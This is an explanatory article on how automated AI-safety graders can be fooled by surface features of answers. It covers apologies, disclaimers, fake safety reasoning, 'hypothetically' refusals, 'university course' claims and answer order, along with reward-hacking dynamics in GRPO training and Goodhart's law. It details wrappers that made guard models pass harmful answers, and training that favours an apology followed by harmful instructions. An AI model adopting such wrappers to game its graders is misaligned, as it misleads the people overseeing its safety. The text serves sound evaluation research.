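# How surface features of answers raise automated AI safety scores without making the answers safer

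## How automated graders turn answers into safety scores

An automated grader is a program that reads a language model's answer and gives it a label or score for safety or honesty. Developers rely on graders because one round of testing can produce thousands of answers, more than people can read each time a model changes. Papers and company reports publish the results as percentages, and developers can also use the same grader to provide the reward when training a new model. A grader has only the text to work from, and it can react to features such as an opening apology, a disclaimer, or a familiar style as well as to the content. When it does, a score can improve while the answers remain as harmful or false as before.

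### From one request to a percentage

Suppose a tester asks a model to write a fake news story. Models usually decline such requests, so the tester may add an attack, such as a string of odd characters that a program has tuned to break the refusal. Attacking a model to find its faults is called red teaming. The model answers, a grader labels the attack a success or a failure, and the label goes into a count.

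Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe a model that responds to such a request with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. A grader that searches for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack. Trained classifiers can disagree about the answer because only some developers list misinformation among the harms to detect, and language models acting as judges can disagree depending on the criteria in their instructions. A human reader may decide that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone.

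Researchers usually summarize these verdicts as the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the grader judged that the model complied. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report it. Only five develop their own definition of harm, and 23 give none, so in many papers the grader's criteria serve as the definition by default.

The same researchers attacked two Llama chat models with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely reused list, and ran eight graders on the same 1,040 answers. The graders' rates of harmful answers ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Human labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, but a single author did the labelling, so these figures are only a point of reference. All eight graders agreed on 928 answers. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human had labelled harmful.

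Turning verdicts into a percentage involves further choices. A judge that rates harm from 1 to 5 needs a cutoff. In the same experiment, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The number of attempts also matters. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack got a single answer per request, while its rival got 392 and needed only one of them to succeed. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The choice of requests affects the percentage too. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark with 510 distinct harmful behaviours, put the number in AdvBench at 58, so an average over AdvBench counts some kinds of request many times.

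### Kinds of grader and what each receives

The simplest grader is a phrase list, which checks for set expressions without assessing what the answer means. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a baseline of this kind that marks an answer safe if it contains an expression such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and unsafe otherwise. Of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues, 14 used a phrase list, 39 used a classifier and 35 used a language model as judge, often in combination.

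A guard model is a classifier trained to separate safe text from unsafe text, either to filter a live product or to grade answers. Meta's researchers introduced an early one in *Llama Guard* (2023), a language model that sorts both requests and answers according to a list of risk categories. Its successor Llama Guard 4, as Zhou and colleagues ran it, receives the harmful request and the answer as two turns of a conversation and returns "safe" or "unsafe". Alibaba's Qwen3Guard receives a safety policy along with the dialogue and returns one of three labels (safe, controversial, unsafe), a harm category, and a separate line stating whether the answer is a refusal (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The same answers will get a worse safety score if the user counts "controversial" as unsafe rather than safe. The Qwen developers also tried to keep the guard from learning surface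 cues by pairing unsafe requests with safe ones of similar form, such as making a bomb and making a cake, so that the verb alone would not decide the label.

Some classifiers score the answer without the request. OpenAI's moderation tool is one of them, and in the comparison by Wan and colleagues it flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs.

An LLM judge is a general language model with instructions for grading. The instructions may be one line asking for a harm rating, or they may be a rubric, a written set of rules for the judge to apply. Under the general rubric in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the judge checks whether the answer refuses and whether it provides content that would actually help carry out the harmful request. The rubric states that a polite tone or a refusal at the start does not make such content safe. Some judges return a probability instead of words. *Jev-as-a-Reward*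 (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studies Jev, a commercial judge that takes a request, an answer and one yes/no question, and returns the probability that the answer to the question is yes.

Other LLM judges compare answers instead of grading them one at a time. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) had judges choose the safer of two answers to the same prompt or declare a tie. The resulting win rate does not measure how many answers are harmful, because a harmful answer can win against a worse one. The order in which the judge sees the answers also becomes a variable.

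A reward model is a network that developers train on comparisons, usually human choices between answers to the same prompt. It gives each prompt and answer a single score, and a higher score means the answer is closer to what people preferred. If they preferred both harmless and courteous answers, the score combines those preferences without showing how much each contributed.

### Missed harm, refusal and over-refusal

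A grader's false negative rate is the share of harmful answers that it labels safe. Of the 48 answers that the human labelled harmful in Wan and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard 3 missed 3, the phrase list 7, the HarmBench classifier 21 and OpenAI's moderation tool 35. The phrase list did well only because few of those answers contained a refusal phrase. It also counted 27 answers as successful attacks when the human did not.

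Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between such errors and the published figure. Write α for the true share of harmful answers. On average,

reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

In one example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on each. But the reported rates are 0.46 and 0.60, because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems.

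The formula also shows how a score can improve with no gain in safety. If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests, and a grader catches 90% of those answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the reported rate of harmful answers is 22%. Suppose the model then begins every answer with an apology, which lowers the share of harmful answers caught to 60% and changes nothing else. The reported rate drops to 16%, but the model still gives harmful answers to 20% of requests.

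The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Subtracting it from 100% does not reliably give the attack success rate, because an answer can fail to help without refusing. The joke about the Tesla, for example, is not a refusal but would be of little use to a propagandist. An answer can also apologise and then supply everything requested. Some graders therefore report refusal and harm separately.

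A model can also reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything. Researchers can detect this by measuring over-refusal, the share of safe requests that a model declines. Lee and colleagues measured it on the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark and on 1,319 borderline prompts from OR-Bench-Hard. Before they trained it further, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 8.0% of the XSTest prompts and 28.7% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. A guard model identified the refusals, so over-refusal figures depend on a grader too.

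### How a grader becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes answers, a grader gives each one a score (the reward), and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that is now common, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for training on mathematics. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

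Lee and colleagues applied GRPO to safety with eight answers per prompt. For harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the judged probability of harm. The example below uses invented numbers to show how one group of eight answers might look for a request to write a phishing email.

| Answers in the group | Judged probability of harm | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain refusals | 0.10 | 0.90 | +1.60 |
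| Five usable phishing emails | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.73 |
| One apology followed by a usable phishing email | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.44 |

The average reward is 0.35. To get each answer's advantage, the program subtracts this average from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.34. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Training reinforces the plain refusals most. It also reinforces the apology with the phishing email, because its reward is above average, even though that email would be as useful to a fraudster as the five that training discourages.

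When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the answers were wrong, so a grader that gives full marks to eight harmful answers produces no correction. Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, small differences in reward can have a large effect. A group of eight refusals with rewards between 0.95 and 0.97 can produce advantages as large as those in the table. If the refusals differ only in how warmly they apologise, the update will favour warmer apologies.

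GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The program keeps a frozen copy of that model and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from the copy's. It multiplies this divergence by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the quantity that training maximises. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which uses GRPO for questions about video, says the penalty stabilises training and limits drift. Shao and colleagues explain that PPO training adds such a penalty to curb over-optimisation of the reward model. They used a weight of 0.04; Lee and colleagues used 0.001 in their main runs, which leaves the policy much freer to drift. The penalty depends on how far answers depart from what the starting model would have written, not on whether they are harmful, so it holds back real improvements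 in safety as well as a slide into empty apologies.

### What counts as an artifact

An artifact is a feature of an answer that changes the grader's verdict but not the harm that the answer enables or the truth of what it claims. For example, adding "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to the phishing email changes the text, but someone can still copy and send the email.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested an added apology, an invented source, a closing offer of further help and a longer rewording of the same content. They also swapped the order in which the judge saw the two answers. They explain that a grader might respond to an apology because models commonly apologise when they refuse, so apologies and safe answers occur together. If 80% of the safe answers in a labelled set contain "I am sorry", a judge can agree closely with the human labels, but nobody can tell from that agreement whether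 it recognised harm or only the apology.

To keep the content fixed, Zhou and colleagues left every answer unchanged to the byte and only added text before or after it, which guarantees that any harmful instructions survive. Having another language model reword the answer gives a weaker guarantee, since a paraphrase can lose or add a detail. Zhou and colleagues also separate additions that change only the tone, such as a moralising remark at the end, from additions that make a new claim, such as the statement that the material is for an accredited university course. If the instructions work equally well for any reader, the course claim's effect on a harm score is still an artifact, even though the claim is arguably more than style.

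For an honesty score, the same sentence may not be an artifact, because a false statement about a course adds a falsehood to the answer. The invented source is even harder to classify. In a set of tweets claiming that aircraft spray secret chemicals, it may make the misinformation more convincing, so a grader could be right to mark the answer down for it.

Some features that look superficial are part of an answer's content. If someone asks how to clean a bathroom and the answer warns that mixing bleach and ammonia releases a toxic gas, a grader should reward the warning because it is correct and can prevent an injury. "Please stay safe" gives the reader nothing to act on. Three more paragraphs may repeat the first, or they may contain the missing step of a dangerous procedure. Adding "I am not certain of this date" can turn an overconfident claim into an accurate one. A practical test is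 to delete the feature and consider whether a reader could then do, or would then believe, anything different.

To test whether a feature affects a grader, researchers can add it to a fixed set of answers, grade them again, and check whether the verdicts change more often than they do when the grader receives the same input twice. Testing whether a policy would learn to use the feature requires a training run, because the policy has to produce the feature by itself before any reward can reinforce it. The policy may never do so, even if the grader's weakness is easy to demonstrate by hand.

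## Why optimizing a correlated feature raises the score and not safety

A safety score is a stand-in for how harmful or false a model's answers are. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, describes what can go wrong when people try to raise such a score. Its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. The paper calls what people want the goal, and the number they act on the metric or proxy.

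### Four ways a measure fails

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the measure. Suppose a developer samples 100 answers to a harmful request and keeps the one with the best safety score. That answer is probably safer than average, but the grader's random error probably also raised its score, so the score overstates how safe it is. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some error.

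Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization produces cases unlike those in which people observed the original correlation. A guard model may have learned from answers of one or two paragraphs, in which warnings usually accompanied careful advice. If a policy writes ten pages of warnings, the guard has no training examples that show whether such an answer is safe.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone optimizes a feature that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. One example is a grader that gives an answer a higher safety score for opening with an apology, even though the answer then provides a phishing email.

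Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. A company that knows which guard model a benchmark uses could tune its product to pass that guard, whether or not the answers become safer. A sufficiently capable model might also manipulate its grader. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, considered the GPT-3 models they tested too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

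Demski and Garrabrant (*Embedded Agency*, 2019) argue that the forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in a rough order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If so, a policy could begin to exploit apologies while its answers still look fairly ordinary.

### How a feature can accompany safety without causing it

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the causal form with a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Umbrellas and rain are correlated, so someone looking out of a window can use umbrellas to guess the weather, but carrying one does not make it rain.

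When a model declines a harmful request, the refusal can lead it to apologize, and the apology improves its safety score. Manheim and Garrabrant call such a link between the goal and the metric an intermediary. If a developer adds an apology to every answer, the score can rise without any change in what the model will provide. Their taxonomy also covers direct manipulation of the metric, as when a teacher alters students' grades. Similarly, a developer can lower an attack success rate by raising the harm rating an answer needs to count as a successful attack.

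The feature and the goal can also share a cause. In a hypothetical example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model trained on human preferences may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training against that reward model then produces longer answers, but padding does not make an answer more informative, so quality stays the same.

Gao and colleagues also use length to illustrate extremal Goodhart, but here they assume that longer answers really are better within the range covered by the reward model's training data and stop being better beyond it. Lengthening answers of ordinary size without adding information could distinguish the two cases. If readers find the longer versions no better, length was never a cause of quality. They did not run this test, but they mention that in other experiments their optimized policies wrote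 very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Causal Goodhart requires changing the feature, not just choosing among existing cases. Garrabrant made this point in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post that the 2018 paper expands, but wrote that he could not think of a good AI example. Someone who picks the longest of 100 existing answers will probably get an informative one, because length and informativeness are still correlated among those answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers after each update, and it can make them longer without making them more informative.

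### Why an apology is good evidence until every answer has one

A grader that gives weight to apologies is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose that, in the labelled answers from which it learned, 90% of the safe answers and 10% of the unsafe ones contained an apology. Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment. Start with the odds that the answer is safe, judging by the rest of its content, and multiply them by the ratio of the two frequencies:

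odds with the apology = odds from the content × (0.9 / 0.1) = odds from the content × 9.

If the content gives odds of 1 to 5 that the answer is safe, the probability is 17%. With the apology, the odds become 9 to 5, or 64%.

Counting cases confirms the result. A sample of 600 answers with this kind of content would have 100 safe answers and 500 unsafe ones. If apologies appear in 90% of the safe answers and 10% of the unsafe ones, as in the data as a whole, then 90 safe answers and 50 unsafe ones contain an apology. Of those 140 answers, 90 are safe, or about 64%.

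Now suppose that all 600 answers open with an apology. 100 of them are safe, so the chance that any one of them is safe is back to 17%. Apologies are now equally common in safe and unsafe answers, so the correct ratio is 1. A grader that keeps the old ratio will still multiply the odds by 9 and give each answer a 64% chance of being safe. If it labels everything above 50% as safe, it will pass all 600 answers, including the 500 unsafe ones, whereas it passed only 50 unsafe ones among the original answers.

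A smaller change also causes errors. If apologies spread to 45% of unsafe answers and remain in 90% of safe ones, the ratio drops to 2 and the correct estimate for the same answer is 29%. A developer could re-estimate the ratio from newly labelled answers, but the new estimate will also go out of date if the policy keeps changing. Gao and colleagues favour a version of this re-estimation for reward models in general, in which developers collect fresh human judgments at intervals during training and train a new reward model on them.

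### When the gain comes from bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias term + noise.

The bias term covers whatever the judge systematically rewards apart from quality, such as length, flattery or an answer that praises itself. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as training that raises the average bias term while average true quality stays level or falls. When the noise averages out to zero,

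change in average score = change in average quality + change in average bias.

Developers normally see only the score. A ten-point rise could come entirely from better quality, entirely from bias, or from a gain in bias that outweighs a loss of quality. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge to separate the two, and in several training runs the judge's score kept rising while quality levelled off or fell.

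A scoring bias drives training only if the policy's answers differ in the feature that earns the bonus, because a bonus that every answer in a GRPO group receives cancels out. The feature also has to be easier to produce than an equally rewarding improvement in quality. For example, a language model can easily start an answer with a set phrase, but it can struggle to recognise a disguised request for weapon instructions.

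Noise behaves differently from bias. An answer that a developer selects for its high score will tend to score lower on a second grading, because its lucky error is unlikely to repeat. An apology earns its bonus both times, so repeated grading cannot remove it. Gao and colleagues also show how much of a gain survives when noise is the only problem. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, each extra point of score brings an expected quality gain of

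variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

With equal variances, half of the gain is real. Further selection still helps under these assumptions, only by less than the score suggests.

A hypothetical example shows how a grader's bias can change a published percentage. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are harmful. The grader flags 291 of the harmful answers and none of the harmless ones, so the reported rate of harmful answers is 29.1%. Someone then adds a refusal sentence to every answer and changes nothing else. The grader now passes 58 of the 291 answers it had flagged and flags 2 of the 9 harmful answers it had missed.

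| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful answers | 300 | 300 |
| Answers flagged | 291 | 235 |
| Reported rate of harmful answers | 29.1% | 23.5% |
| Missed harms | 9 | 65 |

The figure of 58 out of 291 comes from an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues added a token refusal and a "hypothetically" framing to harmful answers. The other numbers are assumptions.

The reported rate falls by almost a fifth. A developer who reduced the number of harmful answers from 300 to 242, with a grader that still caught 97% of them, would also report 23.5%. A reader could not tell from the published percentage whether a developer had done this or had only added the sentence.

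### When an apology does lead to a refusal

In these examples, the apology is added to an existing answer. But language models usually write one word at a time, and each word depends on those before it, so a model that has written "I'm sorry, I can't" is likely to go on to refuse. The apology may therefore help make the answer safe, and rewarding it could be a crude but workable way to train refusals.

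*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that base models, which have had no safety training, appear safe on harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark when the opening words of a refusal are inserted at the start of their answers. The researchers think this happens because ordinary text rarely follows a refusal with the thing refused, and models learn this pattern before any safety training. They also compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with the corresponding base models and found the largest differences in the first few tokens (words or word fragments). They argue that safety training may take a shortcut by changing mainly how an answer begins.

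Opening words can matter even in models that do not write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in an answer over several steps and can settle later words before earlier ones. In *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), inserting refusal words at an early step substantially lowered the attack success rate of two such base models, LLaDA-8B-Base and Dream-v0-Base-7B. The rate fell at every position tested, but most at the start of the answer. Inserting words that agreed to the request raised the rate in the instruction-trained versions. In experiments like this, a grader that sees the inserted refusal may react to it. Grading only the text the model wrote would separate an effect on the model from an effect on the grader.

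An apology can steer an answer only if it is in place before the model writes the rest. An apology at the end, or a sentence that someone adds afterwards, cannot influence text the model has already written. The rest of the answer must also still depend on the opening in the usual way, and training can change that dependence.

A theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concerns training that maximises a reward while penalising drift from the starting model. In theory, such training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The theorem is that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with this multiplier among the starting model's answers.

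A hypothetical model responds to harmful requests in three ways, and a grader checks its answers against a list of phrases. An apology earns one point of reward, and β is set so that each point multiplies an answer's probability by 10.

| | Apology, then a real refusal | Apology, then harmful instructions | Harmful instructions without an apology | Rate reported by the phrase list | True rate of harmful answers |
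|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Reward for an apology | 62% | 15% | 23% | 23% | 38% |
| Reward for an apology, plus a point for giving the user what they requested | 14% | 34% | 52% | 52% | 86% |

Rewarding only the apology makes this model much safer. The true rate of harmful answers falls from 80% to 38%, and most of the reported improvement is real. Four in five apologies still lead to a refusal, because the reward depends only on the opening and is the same whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows. Some harm becomes harder to see, since harmful answers that open with an apology triple as a share of all answers.

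The outcome changes when a second reward favours helpfulness. An apology followed by instructions now earns two points, while a real refusal earns one. The reported rate of harmful answers still falls, from 75% to 52%, but the true rate rises to 86%. Only 29% of apologies are now followed by a refusal. With stronger optimization, almost every answer would become an apology followed by harmful instructions, and the rate measured with the phrase list would be close to zero.

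This result depends on the model having given disguised answers 5% of the time before training. If it had never given them, multiplying their probability would have left it at zero. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* similarly concludes that training can barely amplify a model's tendency to agree with its users when the starting model's behaviour hardly varies. The calculation also simplifies how training works. Real training updates a network that all answers share, so it can change what follows an apology even when the reward depends only on the opening.

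A penalty on drift from the starting model may do little to prevent this. If the invented model began to apologise every time but otherwise answered as before, its KL divergence from the starting model would be ln 4, or about 1.4. With the penalty weight of 0.04 that Shao and colleagues used, the penalty would subtract about 0.06 points of reward, while the extra apologies would add an average of 0.75.

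### Useless gains and harmful ones

In the example with 1,000 answers, the score improved but the same 300 answers remained harmful. In the last row of the table above, training for the score left the model more harmful than before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first case weak Goodhart and the second strong Goodhart. They write the measure as the goal plus an error and look at how the measure and the goal correlate among the highest-scoring options. Pushing the score further achieves nothing if that correlation is near zero and does damage if it is negative.

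The effect of selecting for higher scores depends heavily on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume for most of their results that the error is independent of the goal. If the goal has fixed limits and the errors follow an exponential distribution, selecting for higher scores improves the goal up to a point, after which the goal stays level. If the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal fades, but extremely slowly. Power-law errors are extreme much more often and can turn the correlation negative, because the top scores then go mainly to options with huge errors.

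Their rough limits on safe selection depend heavily on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal across all options. With power-law errors, they suggest keeping at least the top 14% of options. Choosing the best of eight answers is already stricter, since it keeps only 12.5%. With normal errors, their formula allows selection down to about one option in 50 billion.

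Results about extreme errors apply most directly to reward models, whose scores have no fixed upper limit. A safe-or-unsafe label can be off by at most one point. The phrase list in the table above gave only such labels, but training against it still did damage once a second reward favoured harmful instructions. All of the list's errors were on harmful answers, so they were not independent of the goal.

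Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that the goal and the measurement error are independent. In one of their mathematical examples, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and selecting for ever higher scores lowers the expected goal to its minimum. In another, the goal and the error are normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error. The expected goal then keeps rising even as its correlation with the score disappears among the top scores, an outcome they call benign. A grader's declining accuracy on high-scoring answers is therefore a warning, but it does not prove that further training is making the model worse.

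Gao and colleagues observed harmful over-optimization in an experiment. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized policies against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores continued to rise. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

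R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the optimization strength above). The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the decline began later. A KL penalty did not raise the quality that a policy reached at a given distance from the starting model. It acted like stopping the training earlier, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

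They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, and expect causal Goodhart to look more like noise, where part of each gain in score brings no gain in quality. Their experiment tested general preferences between answers to ordinary instructions, so it does not show how quickly a safety grader would fail. It also could not detect artifacts that raised the large model's score as well as the small ones'. If an apology or extra length did this, the experiment would have counted the increase as a real improvement.

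## Experiments that edit fixed answers: apologies, refusals and disclaimers

To test whether an apology affects a grader, researchers can have it grade the same answers with and without one and count how many verdicts change. If nothing else differs, a consistent change must come from the apology. The count measures the apology's effect on the grader, but not how often models would apologize before giving a harmful answer, because the researchers added the apologies themselves.

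Some verdicts change even without an edit. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran their 11 judges at temperature zero, a setting that many researchers expect to make a model's output repeatable. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes, Llama 3 70B 4.2% and GPT-4o 3.1%. This happens partly because server software groups incoming requests differently on each run, which slightly alters the arithmetic and can change the verdict when a judge rates two answers about equally safe. Most of the changes cancelled out, and overall win rates moved by no more than 0.6 points.

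Newer judges are noisy too. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, they changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated a request, added a random string to the instructions or swapped the order of two arguments. The researchers chose items likely to leave a judge uncertain, so the rates may be lower on ordinary answers. A 3% change in verdicts after an edit could be a real effect with one judge but indistinguishable from noise with another.

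### An apology in two kinds of comparison

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took 576 prompts written by safety annotators and paired answers from five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, to make 2,303 pairs. Half of the pairs concern child sexual abuse material, so the averages depend heavily on that category. The rest cover sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. For each pair, a judge had to name the safer answer or declare a tie, without explaining its choice.

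The apology in this study is one sentence in which the chatbot says it is sorry and cannot respond, so it is also a refusal. The researchers added it to the start of answers and left the rest of the text unchanged.

In the tie test, the judge compares an answer with a copy that has the extra sentence. The correct verdict is always a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge prefers the edited copy, minus the percentage in which it prefers the original. A judge that always prefers the copy with the apology scores 100, and one that always prefers the original scores −100. A score of zero can mean that the judge declared ties or that its mistakes were split evenly between the two versions.

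The win-rate test is closer to how developers use such judges. The researchers take pairs of answers by two models and record how often each model wins. They then add the apology to every answer from one model and measure how much its win rate changes. They repeat this for the other model and average the two changes.

| Judge | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate test | Position, win-rate test |
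|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

In the last column, a positive number means that the judge favours whichever answer comes first.

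Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy in the tie test, most of them strongly, but no judge's win rate moved by more than 15 points. The two answers in a tie test are identical except for the apology, so even a slight preference for apologies can decide every pair. Win rates compare answers from different models, which also differ in content, usually by enough to outweigh the apology.

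Suppose a judge compares answers by scoring each one, and adds one point for an apology. If two answers are otherwise identical, the one with the apology always wins. Now suppose the answers come from two different models, and their scores before the extra point differ by anything from −10 to +10, with every gap equally likely. The same bias then changes the winner only when the apologising answer was behind by less than one point, which happens in 5% of pairs.

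The tie test is therefore sensitive enough to detect a bias but doesn't reliably show how much damage the bias does. The win-rate test is a better measure of the damage, but it assumes an extreme case in which one model apologises before every answer and the other gains nothing. If one model opened with an apology in 40 more of every 100 answers than its rival, a 15-point effect would shrink to roughly 6 points, which could still reverse a close ranking. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that the models in such comparisons sometimes differ by less than the effects measured in their study.

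Larger judges were not reliably less sensitive to apologies. In the win-rate test, the smaller model was more sensitive in four of the five families, but the tie test showed no clear pattern. Choosing the judge that agreed most with human annotators would not have helped either. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement but a tie-test score of 66, while Command R Plus had the joint-lowest agreement and was almost unaffected by the apology. The study does not explain why Command R rated apologetic answers lower.

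### Invented sources, offers of help and order

An invented source had the opposite effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant expected citations to look safe, because safe answers about misinformation often cite something. But in the tie test, adding the source raised the score only when Llama 3 8B was the judge, and only by 2 points. It lowered the score by 48 points with Command R, 19 with Llama 3 70B and 16 with Claude 3 Haiku. In the win-rate test, the effects ranged from zero to a loss of 8 points.

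Only 131 of the 2,303 pairs involved misinformation, so the risk that a false citation makes misinformation more convincing cannot explain most of Command R's reaction. The researchers do not determine the cause.

A closing offer of further help mattered much less. The researchers tested it because models often offer help with something else after they refuse, so a judge could associate the offer with safety. In the tie test, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo marked it down by 17 and 14 points respectively, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured it by 10. The offer changed no win rate by more than 2 points. Rewording an answer at greater length had similarly small effects on win rates.

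The order of the answers moved win rates more than the apology did. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the second answer by 29 points and GPT-4o mini by 23, while Llama 3 70B favoured the first by 18. Most judges did better in the tie test, probably because they could recognise two identical texts. Position bias is also easier to remove, because a developer can run every comparison in both orders and average the results, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did when they measured the other artifacts. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of an apology, because the apology is in the answer in both orders.

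The 11 judges date from 2023 and 2024, and judges have improved since then, at least at judging general answer quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured the bias of several judges across 12 features. The average bias rate was 35.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 10.2 and 12.4 for four newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 3.1 for authority and 9.6 for position, compared with 28.2 and 52.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Progress was uneven, though, as Kimi K2 still had a position rate of 25.4.

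*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the LLM judges of 2026, although appeals to authority and changes of sentiment still affect them. The position figures for the 11 older judges therefore no longer describe current judges. Neither study graded safety, so they don't show how far the apology effect has faded.

### Nine additions to 600 answers

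Most published attack success rates come from graders that label one answer at a time. Zhou and colleagues tested eight such graders on 600 answers from JailbreakBench, a public collection of language model attacks and the answers they produced. The model had complied with a harmful request in half of the answers and refused in the other half.

They call a fixed piece of text before or after an answer a wrapper. Six of their wrappers try to make a harmful answer look safe:

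- a disclaimer
- a reflection on ethics
- a fake passage of reasoning about safety
- a closing moral
- a claim that the material is for a university course
- a refusal that then continues "hypothetically"

The other three are meant to make a refusal look dangerous: a closing lecture about harm, an opening that names harmful topics, and a sentence that promises the requested information.

The flip rate counts only answers that a grader labelled correctly before the addition, so every flip is a new error. To check that flips were not noise, the researchers had most of the graders label the unedited answers three times. They also used McNemar's test, which compares how many verdicts changed from unsafe to safe with how many changed from safe to unsafe. The two numbers should be about equal if a wrapper has no systematic effect. Testing nine wrappers on each grader makes false positives more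 likely, so the researchers applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result.

The table gives the flip rates for three of the wrappers.

| Grader | Noise floor | Refusal, then "hypothetically" | University course | Reflection on ethics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% | 3.6% |
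| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

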